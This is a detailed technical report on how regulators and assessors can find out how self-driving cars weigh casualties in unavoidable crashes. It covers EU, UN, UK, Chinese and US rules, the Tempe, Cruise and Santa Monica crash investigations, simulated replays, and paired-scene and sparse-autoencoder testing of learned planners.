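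As of May 2026, manufacturers could get EU-wide approval for self-driving vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500, according to the German parliament's research service in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). The European Commission's 2025 action plan for the car industry proposed relaxing such restrictions and extending approval to more uses. An expert group that the Commission formed in 2019 had earlier published 20 non-binding ethical recommendations. It advised managing dilemmas through principles for distributing risk rather than a list of whom to save.

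UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on certain roads but can ask a person to take over. As Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, sets out, it permits an evasive manoeuvre only on three conditions:

1. It is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
2. It doesn't cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path.
3. It doesn't force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

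The second condition forbids a car to swerve into one person to spare any number of others. No other binding text considered here rules this out so plainly. But the condition applies only to swerving, and it doesn't specify which of two people the car should hit if both are in its lane. It also applies to few new cars in Germany. According to the research service, Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their systems at this level of automation because of high costs and weak demand.

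Hölzer argues, much as Davnall does, that braking should be the default in all crash scenarios. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but writes in a private capacity. His proposal seems stricter than the UN conditions, which allow a swerve into an empty lane.

A broader UN regulation, covering systems with no human driver as backup, was due for a vote in June 2026. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new vehicle regulation, so this one could take effect in about early 2027 at the earliest.

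### The United Kingdom, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to travel safely and legally. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The act has no rule about choosing between victims, though the statement could add one. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

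In November 2023, China's industry ministry and three other ministries opened a national pilot programme for automated cars, which focuses on testing, data recording and safe stopping. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation, an early local law on self-driving cars, deals mainly with registration, road use and liability. Neither appears to have a rule on casualties or on giving some victims more weight than others. The industry ministry has also been drafting a mandatory national safety standard, which is worth checking when assessing a Chinese car.

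American federal safety standards regulate equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA included ethical considerations in its 2016 guidance but dropped them from the version it issued a year later. Under rules California adopted in 2018, companies that deploy driverless cars there must also certify that the cars obey traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. The exception includes no method for comparing one person's safety with another's.

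| Text | Counting casualties | Weightings it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission (guidance) | Forbids offsetting victims, may permit general programming to reduce injuries | Age, gender, physical or mental constitution |
| German traffic law and approval regulation | Silent | Personal characteristics; others below occupants |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Silent | Personal characteristics; others below occupants |
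| UN Regulation 157 | Silent, but forbids a swerve that causes a collision | None named |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Silent | None named |
| Chinese pilot programme and Shenzhen regulation | Apparently silent | Apparently none |
| US federal standards | Silent | None named |

Some scholars want the law to require counting casualties. The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the lawyer Lando Kirchmair propose rules for regulators that include saving the greatest number. They cite Bigman and Gray's survey and write that 81.6% of respondents still preferred to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment instead. Hölzer checked the survey's supplementary data and found that the figures appear to be reversed, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment in that part of the study and only 17.9% preferring to save more lives. If he is right, Paulo and Kirchmair lose one of their main pieces of evidence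 about public opinion.

### The duty-of-care proposal

Chris Gerdes and his colleagues at Ford think existing law already answers the question. Ford's policy is to always follow the law, so they asked whether an automated car may ever break a traffic rule. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that they looked beyond the traffic code to appeal court decisions and jury instructions. They concluded that drivers owe a duty of care to all other road users, and may break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision.

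His example is a bicycle that suddenly enters the car's lane. Suppose the car is doing 80 km/h and the bicycle is 33 m ahead. With a delay of 0.28 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 37 m to stop. It needs only 32 m to move 2 m sideways and straighten out.

If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line and passes the bicycle. This departs from the traffic code, but it is necessary to avoid a collision, and the car still meets its duty to everyone. If another car is coming, crossing the line would endanger a driver who has done nothing wrong, so the automated car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can, and hits the cyclist at about 29 km/h. It doesn't compare the cyclist's likely injuries with those of the people in the other car. Gerdes describes this as resolving the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anybody else.

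The rule still requires the car to brake as well as it can for the cyclist. The car has to check only whether a manoeuvre would break its duty to somebody else, not who is at fault, and this is much easier than predicting injuries. Gerdes adds that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability.

The duty-of-care rule, as Gerdes states it, faces a serious objection if the example is changed to include a second lane going the same way, with a car in it travelling at nearly the same speed. Swerving would scrape that car's door, with perhaps a 2% chance of injuring its driver. Staying in lane would mean hitting the cyclist, with perhaps a 50% chance of injuring her seriously. A car that minimised casualties would swerve. Under Gerdes's rule it would hit the cyclist, because the other driver was obeying the law. Many people would find that hard to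 defend, particularly if the cyclist is a child or has swerved around a pothole. Gerdes could reply that the scrape may not stay minor, since the other driver may panic and cause a worse crash. That is a good reason to swerve only when the difference in risk is large, but a weak reason to ignore a difference as large as 2% versus 50%.

The rule also gives no answer when the car owes the same duty to everyone in its path. If five people and one other person unlawfully step into the same lane, and the car can avoid only the five or the one, Gerdes's principle does not determine which. The German Commission was divided over much the same case.

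German law differs from the proposal when there is time to stop. If a driverless car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It may then suggest a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle, which a human supervisor can approve remotely. A supervisor can't help with a sudden problem such as a bicycle 33 m ahead, and according to the government's explanation, the car handles those itself.

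### What an assessor can demand

Germany gives its motor transport authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, unusually strong powers to examine how a car chooses a manoeuvre. A manufacturer applying for approval must submit a safety concept, a functional description of the car and a catalogue of test scenarios, and must formally declare that the car meets the legal requirements, including the ban on weighting human lives by personal characteristics. The authority selects tests from the catalogue, and the approval process must include driving in real traffic. If the catalogue contains no scenario in which every available trajectory hits somebody, the manufacturer's declaration may be the only evidence that the car complies with the ban. Under the government's explanation of the 2021 bill, such declarations could suffice for a transitional period where the authority could not yet check a technical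 requirement.

After approval, the authority can demand documents and technical specifications, and under the approval regulation manufacturers must also give it access to software and algorithms on request. It must revoke the approval if a manufacturer withheld data essential to the decision. Changes to an approved car need approval before use. This matters for driving systems trained by machine learning, because retraining can change how they behave in an emergency without anyone rewriting a rule.

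The data that German law requires cars to store is less useful for this purpose. The owner must save it after accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves, and an injured person can request it to support a legal claim. It includes speed, acceleration along and across the car's path, the software version, and which safety system acted and what triggered it. It doesn't include the people the car detected, the trajectories it rejected or their scores.

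UN Regulation 157 also covers the decision logic, though less directly. Manufacturers must outline the software and show how they determined the system's logic during development. They can keep confidential design documents on their own premises, but must open them to inspection. In Britain, the 2024 act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information about safety. NHTSA can demand internal documents when it investigates a possible defect, often after a crash, but it doesn't approve the planner before the car goes on sale.

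Regulators can ask for a car's decision logic, and UN rules require manufacturers to explain part of it. There appears to be no public record of a regulator examining a deployed car's cost function or training reward to find out how it treats different numbers of victims. For a driving system trained by machine learning, the German authority should request the software and also the reward function, the instructions given to the people who label or rank driving examples, and the rule that applies when every trajectory fails the safety check.

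## What crash records and simulated replays show

Crash investigators sometimes get design details that companies otherwise keep private. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company gave federal investigators the car's log of what it had detected, how it had classified each object and what it had planned to do.

Most crash records contain little about how the car chose a manoeuvre. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County by early October that year. The Waymo car was stopped in 82 of them, so there was hardly any manoeuvre to explain. More than 80% of the crashes caused no apparent injury.

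To learn about decision logic from a crash, an assessor has to trace the software's steps in order: when the sensors first detected the person, how the software classified her, which rule or score then applied, and what the brakes and steering did. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian without slowing down. The software may have failed to detect her, classified her as something else, or classified her correctly and kept the car going because of a rule. Only the third case would show anything about how the software weighs her safety, and a roadside observer couldn't tell it from the other two.

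### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The official account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Shortly before 10 p.m., a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving system hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. These are the main entries in the car's log, with speeds converted to km/h:

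| Seconds before impact | Speed | Category | Predicted movement | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
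| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; starts a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
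| 0.02 | 63 km/h | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The small drop in speed before the alert had nothing to do with her. The car was slowing for a planned right turn.

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict her path because of how it used categories. It predicted an object's movement from the typical goal of its category, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's category changed, the software also discarded its earlier positions, so each change erased the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't allow for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

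Another set of rules applied once the software recognised an emergency. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³ (5 m/s² of extra braking every second). The car then held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. If the hazard remained, the software followed one of two rules:

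- If braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the car braked up to the limits.
- If it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

The second rule applied in Tempe, where Uber's system did not brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. This is the clearest evidence from any of these crashes about whether a car was minimising harm. A planner that minimises expected harm brakes hard even when it can't avoid a collision, because braking reduces the impact speed. Uber's system was therefore not minimising casualties at that moment, or applying a severity weight based on speed.

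Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but she spent about five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

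The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the woman when the emergency began. This makes it possible to estimate what other rules would have achieved from that point:

| Response from 1.2 s before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 63 km/h |
| Brakes at once, within Uber's limits | 50 to 55 km/h |
| Brakes at once, up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 36 km/h |
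| Brakes at once at 9 m/s² | Stops just short of her |

The third row uses the build-up limit that Uber adopted after the crash, and the fourth uses the average braking that Tempe police thought the car could achieve on that road. By these estimates, letting the brakes come on faster would have helped more than removing the wait. A limit on how quickly braking builds up looks like a setting for passenger comfort, so an assessor who searched the code only for collision penalties could easily miss it.

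The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller couldn't choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority when, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber also changed its software to keep each object's earlier positions when the object's category changed, and to allow hard braking to make a crash less severe.

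### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

In Tempe the software put a person in the wrong category. In San Francisco, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise put a collision in the wrong category. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and news reports of its findings give this sequence:

1. A human driver in the next lane, one car length ahead, hit a woman who was on foot. The robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both her and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.
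2. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. It slowed very slightly in the fraction of a second before hitting her.
3. The robotaxi stopped.
4. Its software classified the crash as a side impact. The rule for a side impact was to pull over, whereas a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop.
5. The robotaxi moved off with the woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet (6 m), causing severe injuries, as Fortune (2024) reported.

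Exponent traced the last two steps to three errors. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the wrong position for the car itself, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

Pulling over is a reasonable rule after a scrape along the side, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. But a planner that calculated expected harm could also have made the mistake of pulling over with a person under the car. In an invented example, staying in the lane has a 0.2% chance of injuring someone, and moving off has a 90% chance of injuring anyone under the car. If the software estimates a 0.1% chance that somebody is there, moving off has an expected harm of 0.0009, less than the 0.002 for staying, so the car pulls over. If it estimates a 1% chance,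 the expected harm of moving off rises to 0.009, and the car stays where it is. The calculation therefore prevents the mistake only if the software, just after hitting something, still allows a large enough chance that it has misclassified the collision.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 driverless vehicles to update their software because, according to NHTSA, their collision detection could make them pull over when they should have stayed put. Cruise said that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the San Francisco crash.

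This crash also shows why a useful log has to continue until the car is secured. In early communications with some regulators, Cruise reported that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but did not mention that it then moved again and dragged her. An assessor with only that account would have concluded that the car braked, stopped and waited for help. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the department, Cruise had not disclosed the second movement at a meeting the morning after the crash.

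Koopman (2024) analysed the crash using two reports that Cruise commissioned and published together, neither of which is favourable to the company. The first, a 109-page report by lawyers at Quinn Emanuel, deals largely with who knew what and when. The second is an 86-page technical analysis by Exponent, with parts redacted.

### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a crash involving a Waymo taxi. At about 8:30 a.m. the taxi dropped off a passenger beside an elementary school, turned left and drove north, empty, along 24th Street at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round the front of it and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The taxi braked but hit her near its front right headlight.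 She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard, and was travelling at less than 6 mph (10 km/h) when it hit her. That speed is the company's own figure, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not give one.

The car had no good way to steer around the girl, because the queue blocked the left side and she was running to the right. She had already crossed most of the car's width, so she would probably have got clear if the car had arrived a fraction of a second later. Braking was the best response under every design considered so far (a fixed rule, a general collision penalty, a severity weight or a count of casualties), so the crash can't show which one the car used. The public accounts also omit how the software classified her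 and which rule or score made the car brake.

After the impact, the car behaved differently from Cruise's and stopped almost immediately. A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb. The NTSB's account doesn't explain whether the software would have kept the car stopped without that help, a question the San Francisco crash raises.

The car's approach speed deserves more attention than its last second before impact. The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph zone. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before hitting her, which reduced the square by 17² − 6², or 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so a car braking equally hard from 15 mph at the same spot would have stopped before reaching her, as would one travelling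 at any speed below about 16 mph. A slower car would also have arrived later, when she might already have crossed. Koopman's argument that schoolchildren nearby already called for extra caution is therefore strong, even though the car was well under the 25 mph limit.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the Waymo car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles in the area. The investigation also covers speed limits in and around school zones and Waymo's response after the impact.

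The Santa Monica investigation appears to have no outcome yet. The NTSB's account of 3 March 2026 leaves the probable cause open. On 9 November NHTSA announced a separate query into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but gave no result. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news item from later that month, described the Santa Monica investigation as still under way.

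### Reports that mention no casualty calculation

None of these accounts mentions software that estimates how many people would be hurt. This is some evidence that no such software exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the investigators would have mentioned the software if it existed.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a car counts casualties, then reads a report that doesn't mention a count. The assessor's estimate should fall to about 1% if reports on cars that count casualties would mention it nine times out of ten, but only to about 7% if they would mention it three times out of ten.

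The Tempe report is fairly strong evidence that the car's emergency rules did not count casualties, because the NTSB described what the car did on each branch and neither branch took injuries into account. The report gives less detail about how the planner ranked paths before an emergency. For San Francisco, parts of the technical analysis are missing, and the crucial mistake came after the impact. For Santa Monica, the public accounts contain almost nothing about the planner, so the fact that they don't mention a casualty count is very weak evidence that the planner didn't use one.

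Each of the three crashes also involved only one person in the car's path. In that case, a planner that multiplies harm by the number of people behaves the same as a planner that ignores the number. Investigators had no reason to look for a multiplier, and wouldn't have seen its effect in the log.

### Replaying a crash with a different driver

A simulated replay reconstructs a crash from logs and video, then puts different software or a model of a human driver in control of the car. This can show whether another way of driving would have avoided the collision, which the original record does not. The result depends on which parts of the crash the replay keeps unchanged.

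Volvo replayed the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on. Nobody knew exactly how the woman would have moved if the car had slowed, so the company simulated 20 variations of her walking speed and angle. The braking came on 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 variations, mostly because the slowed car arrived later and she had time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

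Uber replayed the sensor data with software from September 2018. It told the NTSB that the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A car travelling at 72 km/h covers 80 m in four seconds, and it can stop within that distance by braking at about 2.5 m/s², which is ordinary braking and needs no emergency rule.

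Both companies stood to benefit from a good result. Volvo also assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, even though the crash happened at night. Uber's sensors had detected the woman, but Uber's software had misclassified her. Volvo's replay is good evidence that earlier or stronger braking would have helped, but weaker evidence that its system would have recognised her in time.

Waymo used a model of a human driver to replay the Santa Monica collision. It reported that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h), compared with less than 6 mph for its car. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed. Its earlier collision tests used a similar standard, which is more demanding than one based on an average driver, who may be tired or glancing at a phone.

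Waymo did not publish the model's response time or braking rate with the 14 mph figure, but the speeds allow a rough estimate. At a steady braking rate of 8 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.2 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 m. At 17 mph, the Waymo car covers the 2 m difference in about a quarter of a second. The comparison therefore implies that the car's brakes took effect about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person's would have. That is plausible, but the result depends heavily on the assumed response time. The simulated human would have hit at about 12 mph after braking a tenth of a second earlier, or at about 16 mph after braking a tenth of a second later.

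The main objection is that Waymo measures its cars against a model it built itself. Peer review can check whether a model predicts human responses reasonably well, but it doesn't check the inputs to a replay that the company runs after a particular crash. The simulated driver's starting speed matters even more than the response time. If the simulated driver starts at 17 mph because the Waymo car did, the replay tests how quickly a human would react but not whether a human would have chosen to drive more slowly. A parent who knew the school might have been doing 12 mph, and could have stopped even with slower reactions.

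Waymo's newer Reference Driver, its model of a careful and competent driver, could partly answer this objection. Waymo published it with Delft University of Technology in *Nature Communications* in 2026, so it received some outside scrutiny from academic co-authors and reviewers. A careful driver should slow down before a hazard appears, so an assessor should check whether the model sets its own speed on the approach or is given the speed of the car it replaces. There appears to be no published replay of Santa Monica with the Reference Driver. The best independent test would be for NHTSA or the NTSB to run one from the original log, with several approach speeds and response times.

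Replays can also show how the software chooses a manoeuvre, if an assessor changes the people at risk and keeps the software the same. An assessor could run the Santa Monica log through Waymo's software with one child and then with two, but the car would probably brake as hard as it could both times, because the road was blocked on one side and the children would be running towards the other. To show whether the number of people affects the choice, the test would need a scene with two usable paths and somebody in each.

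### Injury estimates before release

Waymo does use injury estimates to decide whether its software is safe enough. Its paper *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company scores injury-causing collisions in its tests and also applies twelve criteria before releasing a major software update, entering a new city or introducing a new type of vehicle. Internal safety committees then judge whether the remaining risk is within targets set in advance.

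Suppose engineers run two versions of the software through the same simulated emergencies, with these invented results:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 40 | 60 |
| Average chance of injury per collision | 10% | 5% |
| Expected injury-causing collisions | 4 | 3 |

A company that cares most about injuries releases version B, even though it crashes more often. Neither version needs to estimate injuries while driving. Version B might brake earlier and harder, so it hits things at lower speeds.

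Estimating injuries is much easier in a test than on the road. The simulator records the speed and angle of each impact, so engineers only have to judge what it would do to a person, and they can take days to do so. A car in an emergency would first have to predict whether each impact will happen. Engineers also use the test estimates to compare versions of the software over thousands of scenes, whereas a casualty-minimising planner would use its estimates to compare the people in front of the car.

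If a company repeatedly keeps the software version with fewer expected injuries, its cars may come to behave as if they were estimating injuries themselves. They might, for example, hit a parked car slowly to avoid hitting a cyclist at speed. This process may also favour sparing larger groups if the score counts injured people, but not if it counts injury-causing collisions, because a crash that injures five people then counts the same as a crash that injures one. An assessor should therefore ask which unit the release score uses, and whether the tests include scenes in which the car can hit either a group or one person.

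Waymo uses injuries as an outcome measure once its cars are on the road. Its safety data compares crash rates at several levels of severity with benchmarks for human drivers. Over 271 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, the company reported 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse and 93% fewer crashes involving pedestrians, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the data on robotaxis still reflects limited operating conditions.

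Even if these figures are exactly right, we can learn little from them about how the cars choose a manoeuvre. A fleet that keeps its distance, slows down early and brakes promptly would have few serious crashes whichever of the designs it used. The figures also count crashes rather than people. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, but that number doesn't show how many people each of those crashes would have hurt.

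### Test drivers hurt by hard braking

Braking first can injure people, mainly those inside the car. TechCrunch found in data from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, that test drivers for Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had suffered whiplash and sprains from hard braking and sudden manoeuvres in 2024 and 2025. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises the findings. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, most of them due to aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

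In at least two other Waymo incidents, the car braked hard for no clear reason, possibly because it had detected an obstacle that wasn't there. Zoox drivers described sudden stops for debris that didn't exist. Some of the stops happened because the driving system shut down completely after an internal fault, so they were fallback manoeuvres rather than responses to a hazard. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles driven in testing. Waymo said safety is its main priority.

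These injuries make Uber's worry about false alarms in 2018 easier to understand, but they don't justify its solution, the one-second wait. Uber later removed the wait and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, a speed at which sudden braking is less dangerous and the car has more time to check what it has detected.

How readily a car should brake depends on a comparison of harms. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian would injure her 30% of the time, that a hard stop injures somebody in the car 0.1% of the time, and that braking would prevent the collision. If p is the probability that the pedestrian is really there and in the car's path, braking reduces expected injuries when

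p × 0.3 > 0.001

which means whenever p is above about 0.33%. If the passengers are frail or unbelted and a hard stop injures somebody 1% of the time, the threshold rises to about 3.3%. These figures are invented, and neither Waymo nor Zoox appears to have published its threshold. An engineer could do this calculation once, at a desk, and give the car a single number. On the road the car would only compare p with that number, and a search of its software would find a braking threshold with no injury estimate anywhere near it.

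## Testing a learned driver with paired scenes and internal features

An assessor can read a braking threshold in a car's code, but needs experiments to find out whether a neural network counts casualties. The assessor first changes the scene, then changes the network's internal activity.

### Building the scenes

Paired scenes are two scenes that differ in only one feature. Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 80 km/h when a pedestrian comes into view 34 m ahead. Another person is standing level with her in the next lane. With a delay of 0.28 seconds, the car needs 37 m to stop and 32 m to change lanes under control. It will hit the pedestrian at about 25 km/h if it brakes, or the other person at nearly 80 km/h if it swerves. The assessor runs this scene, then runs it again with five pedestrians ahead instead of one.

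Suppose a collision injures a person 30% of the time at 25 km/h and 95% of the time at 80 km/h (both figures are invented). With one pedestrian ahead, braking gives 0.3 expected injuries and swerving gives 0.95, so a car that minimises injuries brakes. With five ahead, braking gives 1.5, so it swerves. A car that minimises only deaths might brake both times, because slow impacts rarely kill. The assessor should therefore vary the speeds and distances so that, under each rule the car might follow, some pairs make braking and swerving nearly equal.

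If the car swerves more often for five people than for one, this may be because the group blocks more of the lane or is easier to detect. If the software responded to the group 0.2 seconds sooner, the car would need only 33 m to stop. It would stop in time for the five but hit the one, even if it gave no weight to the number of people.

A learned driver may also respond to how crowded a scene is. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two driving networks, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, on recorded scenes with all the other vehicles removed. Both networks left the road more often and made less progress, even though driving should have been easier, probably because their training scenes nearly always contained other traffic. Adding four people to a scene could likewise change a car's steering for reasons unrelated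 to harm.

Extra scenes can separate these explanations. In the table, "swerve" means the car swerves more often than it does with one person ahead. The person in the next lane is present in every scene.

| Scene | If the car responds to people in view | If it responds to obstacles in its path | If it responds to people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person ahead | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| One ahead, four on the far pavement | Swerve | Brake | Brake |
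| One ahead, among four person-sized bins | Brake | Swerve | Brake |
| Five people ahead | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |

The assessor can reduce the difference in detection by hiding everyone behind the same van and revealing them at the same moment, with the nearest person always at the same distance. The assessor can also record when the planned trajectory first changes. If the car reacts sooner to five people than to one, the assessor should compare only pairs with matching reaction times.

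A test should measure the trajectory, because a model's answer to a question about the scene can be unstable. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) put driving dilemmas to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It classed 87% of the answers from the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL as egoist and 99% of the answers from a larger version as utilitarian, though neither model was steering a car.

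*CARE-Drive* (2026) uses a method closer to paired scenes. It asks a vision-language model whether to overtake a cyclist on a road where passing is forbidden. It keeps the model and prompting method fixed while varying factors such as the time to collision with oncoming traffic, whether a vehicle is behind, and how urgent the passenger's trip is. An assessor could vary the number of people at risk in the same way, but would need a simulator to see the resulting manoeuvre.

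### How many scenes the test needs

Learned drivers don't always choose the same manoeuvre, so the assessor has to compare rates. Suppose a car swerves in 10% of scenes with one person ahead and in 20% of scenes with five. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. If the assessor uses one set of scenes for one person and an unrelated set for five, each set needs

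n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.1, p₂ is 0.2 and p̄ is their average, 0.15. This gives (0.99 + 0.42)² / 0.01, or about 199 scenes in each set and 398 runs in all.

Pairing usually reduces the number. Much of the variation between runs comes from the road, the weather and the speed, which are the same within a pair. Pairs in which the car does the same thing both times reveal nothing about the effect of numbers, so the test uses only the pairs that differ. Let b be the share of pairs in which the car swerves only for five people, and c the share in which it swerves only for one. The number of pairs needed is

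n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

| Swerves only for five (b) | Swerves only for one (c) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 77 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 18% | 8% | 202 |

In every row, the car swerves for one person 10% of the time and for five people 20% of the time. In the last row, the two runs in a pair are unrelated, so pairing has no advantage. A network such as Alpamayo, which starts each trajectory from random noise, would tend to produce results like those in that row. The assessor can avoid this in simulation by giving both runs the same noise.

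The pairs must also differ from one another, because one junction under 77 slightly different skies is closer to one scene than to 77. If the car behaves identically in all 77 pairs, the number of people probably affects its behaviour in fewer than about 4% of scenes like these, but the assessor can't conclude that it never does.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Paired scenes can show that the number of people changes a manoeuvre, but not always why. To find out why, researchers look at the network's internal activity, which at any one stage is a list of numbers. A single number in the list seldom has a single meaning. Suppose a network represents a red light by (0.6, 0.8) and a pedestrian by (0.8, −0.6). In a scene with a red light at strength 1 and a pedestrian at strength 2, the activity is (2.2, −0.4), and each number depends on both the light and the pedestrian.

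A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns the activity x into a list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

x ≈ Dz

Each column of D is one feature's pattern of activity. Training reduces the error ‖x − Dz‖² while allowing only a few features to be active at once. The autoencoder learns the features without labels, and researchers name them afterwards, usually by looking at the scenes in which each one is strongest, so the names are guesses.

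Researchers can also test a feature's effect by raising or lowering its strength in z, rebuilding x, and running the rest of the driving network on the altered activity. If the trajectory changes, that feature's pattern of activity affects the manoeuvre. If the trajectory stays the same, the feature may only accompany something else that affects the manoeuvre.

### The Purdue planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues at Purdue University applied this method to a small planner they had built. The planner receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and the intended route (left, right or straight). It then proposes 50 trajectories for the next five seconds and picks one. The team trained it on 250,000 examples of recorded driving from a Waymo dataset. It scores each trajectory by predicting how far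 it is from the human driver's, so the training includes no penalty for a collision, regardless of the number of people involved.

The autoencoder had 384 features, of which at most 24 could be active at a time. Some features tended to switch on together, and they formed four groups:

- slow or stopped, going straight;
- fast, going straight;
- turning left;
- turning right.

The features also matched braking behaviour to some extent. When the team assigned each test scene to its most active group of features, the group matched the intended route in 98.3% of scenes. But the planner receives the route as an input, so this result shows only that the autoencoder preserved information the network already had, not that the network had worked out anything about the road.

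To isolate the effect of the image, the team reran 9,000 images with different routes and past motions. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combinations with route and motion accounted for another 18.5%. About two thirds of the variation therefore did not depend on the image.

The team next paired photographs with edited copies. An object detector listed what was in each photograph, a vision-language model suggested one suitable change, and an image editor made it. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. Of the edits, 193 turned a green light red, 46 added a stop sign, and 145 added a pedestrian. In one published example, turning the light red changed the planner's trajectory from driving on to a full stop.

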